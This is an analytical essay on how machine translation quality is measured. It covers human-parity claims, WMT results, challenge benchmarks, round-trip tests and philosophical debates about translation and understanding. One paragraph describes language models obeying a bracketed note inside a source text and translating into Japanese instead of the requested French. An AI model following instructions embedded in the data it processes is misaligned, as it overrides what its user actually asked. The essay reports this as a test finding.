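| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |

Google summarised this as a reduction in translation errors of roughly 60%, although the six figures average 69%. The raters had not counted errors. The last column comes from their average scores:

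share of gap closed = (neural − statistical) ÷ (human − statistical)

The result therefore depends on the human translations as well as the machine's. If the human Spanish translations had averaged 5.45 instead of 5.50, the same machine output would have closed about 96% of the gap.

Google described the test material as "isolated simple sentences" and claimed only that its system approached the accuracy of average bilingual translators on some test sets. The team found that BLEU, the automatic score based on shared word sequences, could rise without raters noticing any benefit. Extra training aimed at BLEU raised the score on English–French news from 40.35 to 41.16, while the raters' average went from 4.46 to 4.44.

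### Microsoft's claim

In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), Hassan, Aue and colleagues at Microsoft defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a machine's translations of a test set and their scores for the human translations.

Microsoft tested its systems on about 2,000 sentences from WMT's 2017 news test. Bilingual raters saw one Chinese sentence with one English translation, without the rest of the article, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the translation conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a new professional translation commissioned by the company averaged 68.5. The difference was not statistically significant, so the system met the definition of human parity.

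The system also scored significantly higher than WMT's own reference translation, which Hassan and colleagues regarded as done by non-professionals. Whether the system equalled or beat human translators therefore depended on which translators it was compared with.

### Why "no significant difference" is weaker than "equal"

A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, the gap is not significant if the result is above 5%. The translations may then be equally good, or the evaluation may be too small, or its raters too inconsistent, to detect a difference.

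Suppose raters comparing human and machine translations would prefer the human one 55% of the time in the long run. An experiment with 200 comparisons would miss this preference about three times in four. Detecting it four times in five would take about 780 comparisons. Under Microsoft's definition, a small experiment is therefore more likely than a large one to find parity when raters do prefer the human translation.

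To show that two sets of translations are nearly equal, researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough ratings to rule out a larger one. For the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one set, they might require the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, to lie between 47% and 53%. That takes more than 1,000 comparisons even if the raters have no preference.

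### Whole articles and original texts

Microsoft published its translations, so others could rate them again. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk did so in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018). They hired professional translators as raters, used only articles originally written in Chinese, and asked which of two English versions was better. The raters judged some material as single sentences and some as whole articles. These are rounded percentages of all the judgments.

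| | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50 | 9 | 41 |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37 | 11 | 52 |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32 | 17 | 51 |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22 | 29 | 50 |

The test in the first row resembles Microsoft's experiment and also found no significant difference. In the 189 sentence comparisons where raters had a preference about meaning, they chose the human translation 86 times, or 46%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 53%, so the data are consistent with anything from a clear preference for the machine to a slight one for the human. In the other three rows, the preference for the human translation is significant. Microsoft had not asked its raters about fluency.

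Raters who see only single sentences miss inconsistent names. One of the articles was about a service for getting badly parked cars moved. The human translator called it "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, but the machine called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. The last two names look acceptable on their own, and only a reader of the whole article would see that they refer to the same service.

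In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and to keep some of the phrasing of its source, so part of the machine's task was to turn English-like Chinese back into English.

Raters ranked the translations, and a method designed for rating players of games converted the rankings into scores. For text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. For text originally written in English, the scores were 1.06 and 0.77, which did not differ significantly. Professional translators agreed with one another more than other raters did (0.25 against 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they separated human from machine translations more clearly.

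Microsoft's claim was true by its own definition, and its system was a real advance. But when raters read whole articles by Chinese writers, they judged the same machine translations to be worse than the human ones.

### The human reference slips

WMT has since applied several of these lessons. In 2025 all its source texts were originally written in the source language, and raters saw each passage as part of a longer document. Even with these changes, human translations have fared worse against machine translations than they did before.

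Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, reviewed the WMT contests in which raters marked each error and how serious it was. The human reference translation came first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024.

Coming first is a strict requirement when one human translation competes with a dozen or more machine translations. If 14 machine translations and one human translation were equally good, the human one would come first only one time in 15. WMT's official results use a less strict measure, which groups translations by whether a significance test can separate them. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human reference was in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs.

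A reference can also rank low for different reasons. The English–Spanish reference of 2024 came eighth of 15, but raters found errors in only 19% of its passages. Many of the machine translations were nearly flawless too, so small differences decided the order. The Chinese–English reference of 2023 came 12th of 16, with errors in 87% of its passages, so its rank seems to reflect a poor reference more than strong machine translation.

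In 2025, according to Kocmi and colleagues, the human reference was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system for 14 of them. The groups are based on the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes the difference between two systems' scores on each passage, ranks the differences by size and checks whether the large ones mostly favour the same system.

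The organisers wanted hard texts because translation systems had become very capable. For news, speech and social media, a program predicted from the source text alone how hard each document would be to translate, and the organisers kept the hardest. Raters then judged the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. The results therefore apply to hard texts, and everyday texts would probably produce more ties.

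This table covers the 11 language pairs for which the organisers report both the group of the human reference and the number of raters. Agreement is the correlation between different raters' scores for the same passages.

| | Group of the human reference | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Arabic (Egyptian) | 1 | 3 | 0.96 |
| English to Estonian | 1 | 8 | 0.53 |
| English to Icelandic | 1 | 5 | 0.69 |
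| English to Japanese | 1 | 40 | 0.28 |
| English to Chinese | 2 | 39 | 0.23 |
| English to Ukrainian | 2 | 2 | 0.64 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2 | 7 | 0.35 |
| Czech to German | 2 | 1 | – |
| English to Czech | 3 | 1 | – |
| English to Russian | 3 | 6 | 0.36 |
| English to Serbian | 4 | 4 | 0.57 |

Two of the results in which human translators lost, Czech to German and English to Czech, rest on one rater each. Those raters may well have been right, but there is no second rater to check them against. The English–Chinese result comes from 39 raters who hardly agreed with one another.

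Results also varied strikingly between languages. The Icelandic reference scored 20 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best machine, on a 100-point scale. A general claim that machines had, or had not, caught up with translators by 2025 would be wrong for several of these languages.

Scores also depend on the raters' instructions. Fiction received the highest scores, which surprised the organisers. They suggest that raters who look for errors may give high marks to a translation that has none, even if it loses the author's voice.

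### The system that came first until people read it

WMT received far more translations in 2025 than people could rate, so the organisers first ranked them automatically and sent the highest-ranked ones to human raters. The model Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human raters placed it considerably below the best systems, although it was the best of the small open models.

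The organisers had already warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic rankings may favour systems that produce many translations and use an automatic score to pick one. Some entrants had also trained their models on one of the scores in the ranking, which can raise a system's score without helping readers.

*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case from building substitute references for WMT's 2026 contest. The researchers collected up to 26 machine translations of each document and used automatic scores to select the best. For 54 of the 198 documents that were supposed to be translated into Kazakh, the selected translation was in another language, nearly always Russian. The scores favor fluent text that matches the source in meaning, but they do not reliably detect when it is in the wrong language.

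Kanojia's group fixed that problem, but human raters later exposed another. The group used Google's MetricX score to make the final selection, and a translation model called TranslateGemma had the best average score. Human raters gave the selected TranslateGemma translations an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Automatic scores are weakest at telling good translations apart, which is the ability most needed to support claims of parity. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, using eight machine translations of each text from WMT's 2025 data. Picking at random would find the human raters' favourite 12.5% of the time. For English to Chinese, the conventional score that agreed best with raters overall found it 14% of the time. A language model, GPT-5.4, found it 22% of the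 time by comparing the translations in pairs. For English to Russian, the best language model found it 37% of the time.

These figures partly reflect disagreement among the raters. Those who judged the Chinese translations agreed so little that no method could have matched them closely. Tencent measured this kind of disagreement directly in *Hy-MT3*, its report comparing translation models. Ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, so it was common for one annotator to give 60 and another 85.

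Tencent's automatic judge was much more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points when it scored the same translation ten times. A judge can be consistent and still wrong, but this one also did slightly better than the average annotator at picking the translation that experts preferred, 60% of the time compared with 55%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so neither is reliable for judging a single pair of good translations. Averages over hundreds of passages are much more trustworthy, provided the raters' mistakes are not all in the same direction.

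### The 2026 results

WMT changed how it collected human translations and ratings in 2026. According to its published plans (WMT, 2026), the organisers encouraged translators to correct machine output, and many language pairs would have no human reference. Raters would see several translations of a text together.

Kanojia and colleagues analysed the released ratings of 44 entries across 16 language pairs. Human translation from scratch had the highest average score. Machine output corrected by people ranked eighth when all passages were weighted equally, but second when all documents were.

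The switch comes from the spoken texts. Each spoken text was a single passage, while a news article had about 12, so speech made up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents in the sample that Kanojia's group examined. Machine translations scored lower on such material. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, averaged 75 on documents with a video or screenshots and 89 on documents with text alone. The corrected human translations scored slightly higher on speech than on everything else, so they rise when speech counts for more.

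The ranking did not compare entries on equal terms, so first place for human translation from scratch may not mean a reversal of 2025. Human translations existed for only six of the 16 language pairs, and raters did not score every entry on the same passages. The substitute references that Kanojia's group entered covered all 16 pairs, so they allow a rough check.

| | Lead over the substitute references, counting passages | Counting documents |
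|---|---|---|
| Human translation from scratch | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Six of the strongest machine systems, on average | 5.9 | 11.4 |

Each lead comes from texts that both sides translated, but the human and machine rows cover different sets of texts, so the comparison between them is only approximate. It suggests that professional translators and the best machines of 2026 were nearly equal. By contrast, every machine translation in Carroll's 1960s experiment scored significantly below every human one.

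### When the human reference loses

The human reference is one translation, usually by one agency, so a rank below the top group doesn't prove that machines translate better than people. A better translator, or the same one with another day to revise, might have come first. In 2025 different sponsors paid different agencies for different languages, so part of the difference between, say, the Estonian and Serbian results may come from the agencies.

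The rating method can also raise or lower the human translation's standing. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators rated ten Japanese translations of each of 97 English passages from WMT's 2025 test. The study varied how many translations appeared on the screen together. Algharb, a small translation model, had entered the WMT contest.

| Translations shown together | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Algharb | Human | Place of the human translation |
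|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.4 | 80.1 | 75.5 | 5th |
| 2 | 85.4 | 86.2 | 81.2 | joint 4th |
| 3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 3rd |
| 4 | 82.5 | 82.4 | 81.1 | 3rd |

The human translation never ranked first in Zouhar's experiment, but in WMT's official 2025 results the English–Japanese human reference was alone in the top group. Zouhar's group used a subset of the same test texts. Different raters with different instructions were enough to move the human translation from a clear first to third or fifth place. Two raters who scored the same translation in Zouhar's experiment differed by 17 to 20 points on average, several times the gap between the human translation and Gemini.

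Raters may also disagree about what a good translation is. A person who translates from scratch often rearranges sentences or replaces an idiom, whereas a machine's draft tends to stay close to the source, even after correction. A rater who checks phrase by phrase may count some of the human translator's deliberate changes as errors.

Automatic judges provide some evidence of this. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a judge built on a language model that scored the 2026 translations without a reference translation. It gave corrected machine output the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, and human translation from scratch 13.3. Its developers could not tell whether it was scoring polished text higher or free translation lower. Human raters ranked translation from scratch first, which favours the second explanation.

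Automatic scores that depend on a reference translation are also vulnerable to errors in it. Kim and colleagues replaced names in reference translations with other names, so that a painting by Vicente Siso became one by Pablo Picasso. None of the scores they tested reliably detected the errors. Using the altered references to rank nine translation systems reversed up to eight of the 36 pairwise comparisons.

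None of this shows that machines are far behind. Bad references and inconsistent raters could explain a few cases where the human translation scored lower, but in 2025 the human reference fell short of the top group for nine of 15 language pairs, with several separate pools of raters. For some languages and kinds of text, the best machines now match the work of an average qualified translator, a standard that Bar-Hillel thought out of reach in 1960.

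### What a parity result supports

A parity result applies to a particular test, the kind of texts it represents and the way people rated the translations. Microsoft's result supported the claim that bilingual raters who saw single sentences from the news, half of them originally English, did not score its system's translations differently from one set of professional translations. Later experiments did not contradict this claim, which is narrower than "human parity".

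Such a result is useful to a publisher with similar texts and readers, who can reasonably expect similar quality. It is weak evidence of whether the machine understands what it translates, because the average can be high even if the machine mistranslates the few passages where understanding would matter most.

Suppose one passage in 100 depends on a fact like the size of a playpen, and a machine loses 50 points on a passage if it gets the fact wrong. Failing every one of these passages would lower its average score by only half a point. When Kanojia and colleagues compared their substitute references with human translation from scratch, the margin of error was more than a point in either direction, even with 1,363 passages, so the ratings could not have revealed a loss that small.

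Two machines that differed only in this respect would therefore be almost equally likely to reach parity, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. To find out whether a machine can handle passages that depend on such facts, someone has to pick out those passages and score them separately.

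## Where the strongest systems still fail

Average scores hide how systems handle some passages, so researchers build challenge sets, which are collections of inputs chosen to expose a weakness. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) released a recent one, the Last Translation Benchmark, in September, with 3,456 examples in 109 languages. Even the best systems fail most of the examples in its main evaluation subset. But people chose those examples because systems had failed on them, so the results show that the systems are unreliable, but not how often they fail in ordinary use.

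### How an example gets in

Anyone who knows two languages can submit an example, and 307 people had enough accepted to become co-authors of the data set.

1. The contributor writes a text and a correct translation of it. About 5% of the examples also use images, audio or video.
2. Up to ten systems translate the text.
3. The contributor reads their translations and writes one or more pass-or-fail rules, which state what a correct translation must get right.
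4. A language model checks each translation against each rule. The contributor's own translation must pass, and at most two of the ten systems may.
5. Another contributor who knows both languages checks that the errors matter and that an expert translator with the same text could have passed.

A judge giving a general quality score may miss an error for the same reason the translator made it. The rules avoid this problem because they specify exactly what to look for, so the judging model doesn't have to discover the error itself.

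### Two nurses and a world record

One example to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". In English, a nurse can be a man or a woman, but the usual Czech word, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used its plural, *sestry*, so their translations describe two women holding the men's record. The contributor used *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers, which is slightly less specific but fits the sentence.

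A translator can work out that the nurses are men, because only men hold men's records, and that a feminine noun is wrong. The systems all translated "men's" correctly but still used a feminine noun for the nurses. As in the earlier pronoun tests, they followed a word's usual association rather than what the sentence implied.

Pairing it with a sentence about the women's record, for which *sestry* would be correct, would make this a better test.

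### Pass rates on a test made of failures

Zouhar and colleagues tested 29 systems on 911 text-only examples, which they selected partly for difficulty. The table gives results from one checking model, Qwen 3.7 Plus. The last column is the average score the same model gave when it judged the translations without the rules.

| | Passed every rule | General quality score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
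| Human translations supplied by contributors | 99.8% | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.9% | 89.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.4% | 88.5 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 66.0 |

Without the rules, Qwen 3.7 Plus ranked the translations of all three language models above the human ones. With the rules, each system's results varied little across six checking models. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37% to 44% of the examples, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36%. These systems were available by September 2026, and later ones may do better.

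The way contributors chose the examples lowers the systems' scores. An example was admitted only if at most two of ten systems passed it, so those ten can hardly average more than about 20%, however good they are. They averaged 12.8% on the evaluation subset. Because this low average is mostly a product of the admission rule, the differences between systems are more informative. Still, the examples are evidently hard for systems in general, since the best of the 19 systems that played no part in choosing them, GPT-5.6 Luna, passed only 19.4%.

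The human score has the opposite bias, because the benchmark excluded any human translation that failed its rules. Suppose a person and a machine each mistranslate 5% of tricky sentences, independently. About 4.75% of the sentences will be ones that the machine got wrong and the person got right. On a test made only of those sentences, the machine scores 0% and the person 100%, although they are equally good.

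Searching for failures also weakens each one as evidence. Suppose a good system fails on one tricky sentence in ten and a poor one fails on half of them. If a system fails on one such sentence picked at random, the likelihood ratio for good versus poor is 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2. But contributors made about ten attempts for each valid example. In ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, for the good system and 99.9% for the poor one. The ratio is then about 0.65, so finding a failure is only weak evidence that the system is poor.

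The nurse sentence shows that these systems don't always use what a sentence implies about gender, but they could still do so nine times out of ten.

### What the raters had missed

Because whoever wrote a human translation also wrote its rules, Zouhar and colleagues also asked 22 other people, all fluent in both languages, to rate translations of 317 examples from 0 to 100. They scored each translation first without seeing the rules, then again with the rules on the screen.

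| | Before seeing the rules | After seeing the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 81.4 | 90.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Google Translate | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The gap between the human translations and Gemini's grew from 4.4 points to 22.7. The raters may have missed real errors at first, such as an idiom that Gemini translated literally, or they may have noticed problems but thought them minor until they read the rules. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that raters and contributors may differ about which problems matter. The human translations gained 9.4 points, so raters may also have used the rules to understand some choices that had looked like mistakes.

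The raters scored the translations before and after seeing the rules. The earlier scores are a better guide to how readers would judge the translations, while the later ones are better evidence of whether the translations handled the specific difficulty. In the earlier scores, Gemini was close to the human translators even on examples chosen to make it fail.

### Telling the models what to look for

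Zouhar and colleagues then put rules in the prompts of the models that were translating. These are the average pass rates.

| Rules in the prompt | Passed every rule |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| Written by the model itself before translating | 13.0% |
| Written by the contributor | 89.8% |

The models could evidently produce an acceptable translation of most of these texts, so they did not fail because they lacked vocabulary or grammar in the target language. They may have needed the rules because they cannot make the necessary inference, for example from the men's record to the sex of the nurses, or because they can make it but do not notice that the translation depends on it.

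The jump to 89.8% does not show which of these explanations is right, because many of the rules give away the answer. The rule for the nurses specifies that they are men and excludes *sestra*, which leaves nothing to infer. Another defines "babka" as a pastry. Some rules help much less. A rule that requires a creative pun does not supply one, and the rule for a German sentence without vowels only repeats the instructions.

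The small gain from self-written rules fits both explanations too. To write a useful rule about "babka", a model has to identify the right meaning and also recognise that a translator might choose the wrong one. The model was told to write specific rules but not that the text contained a trap. Zouhar and colleagues attribute the gain to the longer reasoning that writing rules involves.

Individual examples suggest that each explanation is right for some failures. The Italian question *Come si dice formaggio in inglese?* asks how to say *formaggio* in English. Most models translated it as "How do you say cheese in English?", which answers itself. They could very likely have explained the problem if asked, so this looks like a failure to notice it. By contrast, one system translated a Hausa sentence about torrential rain as "the rain falls in patches", and another translated it as "This monsoon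 is marked". Those systems probably did not know the expression *marka-marka*, so noticing that it was important would not have helped.

A better experiment would give the model hints that point to the problem without giving the answer. For the nurses, the hint could be to check whether the people in the sentence are men or women. If the model then chose a masculine noun, that would show it could make the inference and had needed only a reminder. If it still wrote *sestry*, the more likely problem would be the inference.

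### What makes the examples hard

Two linguists labelled a sample of the examples by what made them difficult, and a language model then labelled the whole collection. An example could have several labels, and the most common were metaphor (31% of examples), cultural references (29%) and words with several meanings (27%). About 20% depended on a particular variety of a language, such as British rather than American English, and 13% contained slang.

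Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen would be counted under words with several meanings. The knowledge labels cover culture, social conventions, slang, names and the internet, but none is specific to physical facts such as the size of a playpen. The counts therefore cannot show how often systems still fail because they lack such facts. They do suggest that people trying to defeat translation systems in 2026 mostly did it with figures of speech and local knowledge.

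Some difficulties lie in understanding the source text and others in expressing it in the target language. Zouhar and colleagues separated the two by taking 100 examples and changing the target language. In one Hindi example, a speaker calls a small difference "a nineteen-twenty difference". Meta's Llama 4 Maverick translated this into English as a difference of 19–20 thousand, and its Czech translation also kept the literal numbers. The failure in both languages suggests that the model misunderstood the idiom. Examples like this usually remained difficult in a new target language, whereas many that depended on the target language's grammar did not. A rule about noun gender, for instance, would not apply in Chinese, which has no grammatical gender.

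A few failures have little to do with understanding. In one example, a text to be translated into French began with a bracketed note saying that the target language should be Japanese. Most of the language models followed the note and wrote Japanese. Google Translate, one of the weakest systems on the benchmark, correctly translated the note into French with the rest of the text. The language models failed because they treated part of the text as an instruction, which a system that only translates is less likely to do.

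### Translating there and back

Writing thousands of rules takes a lot of human work. A test that takes less work is to translate a text into another language and back, then have a judge compare the result with the original. This needs no human translation, and the judge only has to read one language.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) ran 200 English texts through eight chains of four languages each. A language model compared the final English with the original, deducting 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A score of at least 80 counted as a pass. The table gives the pass rates of two Google models, including Gemini 3 Flash, the best model tested.

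| Languages in the chain | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Three chains of languages with plenty of text | 97.0% | 89.0% |
| Three chains that include languages with less text | 94.7% | 81.3% |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0% | 4.0% |

Each chain has five translations, so errors build up. If every translation had the same independent chance of success, a 97% success rate for a whole chain would mean 99.4% for each translation, and a 40% rate would mean about 83%. The rate for translations into and out of Quechua and Guarani was probably below 83%, since Portuguese and Spanish are much easier for these models. The test cannot show which translation in a chain went wrong.

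Checking a translation by translating it back into English can also miss errors completely. "The box was in the pen" might become *La boîte était dans le stylo*, which puts the box inside a writing pen, and still be translated back as "The box was in the pen". The nurses could become *sestry* in Czech and be translated back as "nurses". In both cases the English would match the original even though the translation was wrong.

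To address the older objections to round trips, Skorobogat and colleagues also tested models on a separate set of idioms, ambiguous words and other difficult cases. The models ranked in much the same order as on the main test, and the stronger ones often preserved an awkward translation instead of repairing it on the way back. This is good evidence that round trips can rank models, but they can still miss the error in the pen example, because *stylo* translates faithfully back into English as "pen".

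Round trips can also penalise good translations. *M-GATE* (2026), another benchmark that uses them, excludes deliberately ambiguous sentences because a translation can usually keep only one of the meanings. It also excludes wordplay that depends on English words sounding alike, which cannot be preserved in another language. All models score badly on such sentences, so including them would not help distinguish good models from bad ones.

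Skorobogat and colleagues also compared models with and without extended reasoning. If models erred mainly because they failed to notice problems, we might expect extra reasoning to help. Gemma 4 passed 89.0% of the texts in the three easiest chains with or without it. On the African and South American chains, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's pass rate from 1.0% to 7.2% but lowered Gemma 4's from 32.0% to 27.2%. These results are only weak evidence about whether models notice problems, because most of the texts were not built around a single trap.

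### When a model barely knows the language

The Last Translation Benchmark gives examples of these failures. In one, systems had to translate a question meaning "What's your name?" from Sandawe, a language of Tanzania, into Arabic. One system's translation meant "Have you seen the rabbit?". Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, declined to translate the question and recommended consulting linguists.

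Someone who has never learned Sandawe could not translate the question either, but nobody would conclude that they do not understand language. The failure is evidence that a system knows little Sandawe, but it is almost no evidence of how well the system understands English or Czech. A person would normally admit to not knowing, though. The benchmark counts both the refusal and the rabbit answer as failures, although the refusal is much less likely to mislead anyone.

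### Errors that read well

Readers can suspect some wrong translations without knowing the source language. Holderness (2026), in *Trust tech translation?*, describes a Facebook translation of a Welsh news story in which two farmers completed an "ethnic harvesting challenge". Holderness quotes a social media user who said the story was about a 24-hour sheep-shearing marathon for charity.

Other errors give the reader no sign that anything is wrong. *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* (Colliander, 2026), a Swedish news article that draws on BBC reporting, describes a medical translation in which μ, the symbol for "micro", had become "milli". This makes a dose a thousand times too large, but the sentence is still grammatical and the unit is real. Carol Bereuter, the medical translator who found the error, thinks that such errors are harder to detect now because the text around them sounds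 natural. In a legal document, *Madame X, épouse Y*, which means that Mrs X is married to Y, was translated as a statement about X marrying Y.

John Zimmerman's Open Knowledge Association, which uses AI to translate Wikipedia articles, recorded what its editors changed in 119 articles across ten language pairs. Colliander reports that the editors altered 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, and that three quarters of their corrections fixed errors the AI had introduced. Only 5–6% of the errors changed the meaning, but Zimmerman concluded that the translations could not be published without review, since an editor has to read everything to find those few.

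François Yvon, a research director at the French research agency CNRS, told the BBC that the real breakthrough would be systems that can flag when they are unsure. For the Sandawe question, a system might do this by detecting that it has little knowledge of the language. The sentence about the nurses is harder because all of its English is familiar. To flag *sestry* as doubtful, a system would have to detect that the choice of noun depends on the word "men's". The models rarely identified problems of this kind when they wrote their own rules.

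## Can a system translate well and understand nothing?

Language models sometimes miss what a sentence implies, as they did with the two nurses, but they also get many such sentences right, and those successes need explaining too. The sufficiency claim is that a machine which translates well thereby understands. Good average quality gives this claim little support, because a system can use word counts to produce passable translations of ordinary sentences. Correct translations of hard sentences are better evidence for it.

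### An argument from hard sentences

Suppose a translator has to put this sentence into French: "Anna and Julie lent Paul and Marc a tent, and they brought it back wet." The grammar allows "they" to be *ils*, for the men, or *elles*, for the women. A reader chooses *ils* because the people who borrow a tent are normally the ones who bring it back.

The argument from such sentences runs as follows.

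1. To translate some sentences correctly, a translator has to work out something about the situation they describe.
2. A system reliably gets such sentences right, including new ones.
3. Nothing cheaper, such as memory or word associations, explains its success.
4. The system therefore contains something that does the work that understanding does in a human translator.

This does not quite reach the sufficiency claim. To conclude that the system understands, one must add that anything which does this work understands.

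Because nobody can list every shortcut a system might use, researchers can't prove that none would work, but they can rule out particular ones by varying the sentence. In this table, one shortcut always uses the masculine pronoun, and the other takes "they" to mean the nearest pair of people mentioned before it.

| Sentence | Correct pronoun | Always masculine | Nearest people |
|---|---|---|---|
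| The women lent the men a tent, and they brought it back wet | *ils* | right | right |
| The women lent the men a tent, and they never got it back | *elles* | wrong | wrong |
| The men lent the women a tent, and they brought it back wet | *elles* | wrong | right |
| The men lent the women a tent, and they never got it back | *ils* | right | wrong |

Each method gets two of the four sentences right, and tossing a coin would get all four right only once in 16 attempts. A system could still pass with a rule that, after "lent", borrowers bring things back and lenders get them back, but that rule is already a small piece of knowledge about lending. Testers could also describe the loan without using the word "lent", or replace the tent with a secret, which nobody can bring back. The more of these variations a set of rules handles, the harder it is to distinguish from a model of what lending is.

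### Is there a right translation to find?

The argument assumes that some translations are right. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine challenged this in *Word and Object* (1960) by imagining a translator who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains the case.

1. A rabbit runs past and the speaker says "Gavagai". The translator writes down "Lo, a rabbit" as a guess.
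2. She has already worked out the speaker's words for "yes" and "no". When she points to another rabbit and asks "Gavagai?", the speaker says yes. When she points to an owl, the speaker says no.
3. A second translator guesses that "Gavagai" means "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part", because the speaker's people may not think in terms of whole objects.
4. Wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of one, such as an ear. Every yes and no therefore supports both translations equally.

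Quine held that there is no fact about which of the translators is right, not that they lack the skill to discover it. In later passages collected in *Materials for indeterminacy of translation* (2017), he says of sentence meanings that "there is nothing to them" beyond what a translator's fumbling procedures can produce. He thought translation manuals were better or worse, not simply right or wrong, and that people judge them by how smoothly conversation and negotiation go. He applied this to the home language too. Someone could translate English into the unknown language with one manual and back with another, and get a perverse version of English that still fitted everything people do.

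If Quine is right, there is no hidden correct meaning beyond how people use the words, so a successful translation cannot show that a system has found one. A critic also cannot object that the system produces suitable French but misses such a meaning. Both points would apply equally to a human translator.

Quine's doubt largely does not apply to the tent sentence. A French speaker who watched Paul and Marc return the tent would accept *ils* and reject *elles*. Quine's rival manuals must fit all such behaviour, so they cannot differ about who returned the tent. The argument requires only that some translations be clearly better than others, which Quine accepted.

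In *A Note on Quine's Theory of Radical Translation*, a reply in a machine translation journal, Dolan (1967) argued that Quine had not established his conclusion. Dolan said the theory relies on a regularity in the behaviour of bilingual people that it cannot explain. The most likely explanation is that people who learn a language use evidence that Quine's rules for translators leave out. All of the evidence together might determine the right translation, even if part of it does not.

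The logic is sound, but Dolan still has to show that the evidence Quine overlooked can distinguish "rabbit" from "undetached rabbit-part".

### His and hers

In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (the Atlantic, January 2018), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter questioned whether machines could translate such sentences at all. He tried Google Translate on several passages. The simplest describes a house in which "everything comes in pairs": he has a car and she has a car, and so on.

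This is difficult in French because *sa* and *ses* agree with the thing owned, so *sa voiture* can mean "his car" or "her car". Hofstadter's own translation adds *à elle* ("hers") and *à lui* ("his") to keep the contrast.

| English | Google Translate | Hofstadter |
|---|---|---|
| his car and her car | *sa voiture et sa voiture* | *sa voiture à elle et sa voiture à lui* |
| his towels and her towels | *ses serviettes et ses serviettes* | *ses serviettes à elle et ses serviettes à lui* |
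| his library and hers | *sa bibliothèque et les siennes* | *sa bibliothèque à elle et sa bibliothèque à lui* |

Google Translate's version no longer shows which of the couple's things are his and which are hers. It also gives one partner a single library and the other several, since *les siennes* is plural. Hofstadter then had the program translate his own French version back into English, and it produced "his own car and his own car".

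Hofstadter concluded that Google Translate "isn't familiar with situations, period", only with strings of words. A friend suggested that a database a million or a billion times larger might solve the problem. Hofstadter disagreed because he thought the system lacked ideas, which more data would not supply. He expected machines to translate admirably only once they were as full of ideas, emotions and experiences as people, and believed this was "extremely far away".

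The failure on the English supports his conclusion more strongly than the failure on the French. To translate the English well, the program had to recognise that the passage contrasts two people's belongings. But translating the French requires no knowledge of couples, because *à elle* makes it explicit that the car is hers. A program could get that wrong simply by being poor at French.

However, Hofstadter reported that nearly every paragraph he chose from the books he was reading led to blunders, so the passages were not just bad luck. *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018), a reply that disputes other parts of his essay, agrees that Google Translate did not usually match even good human translators.

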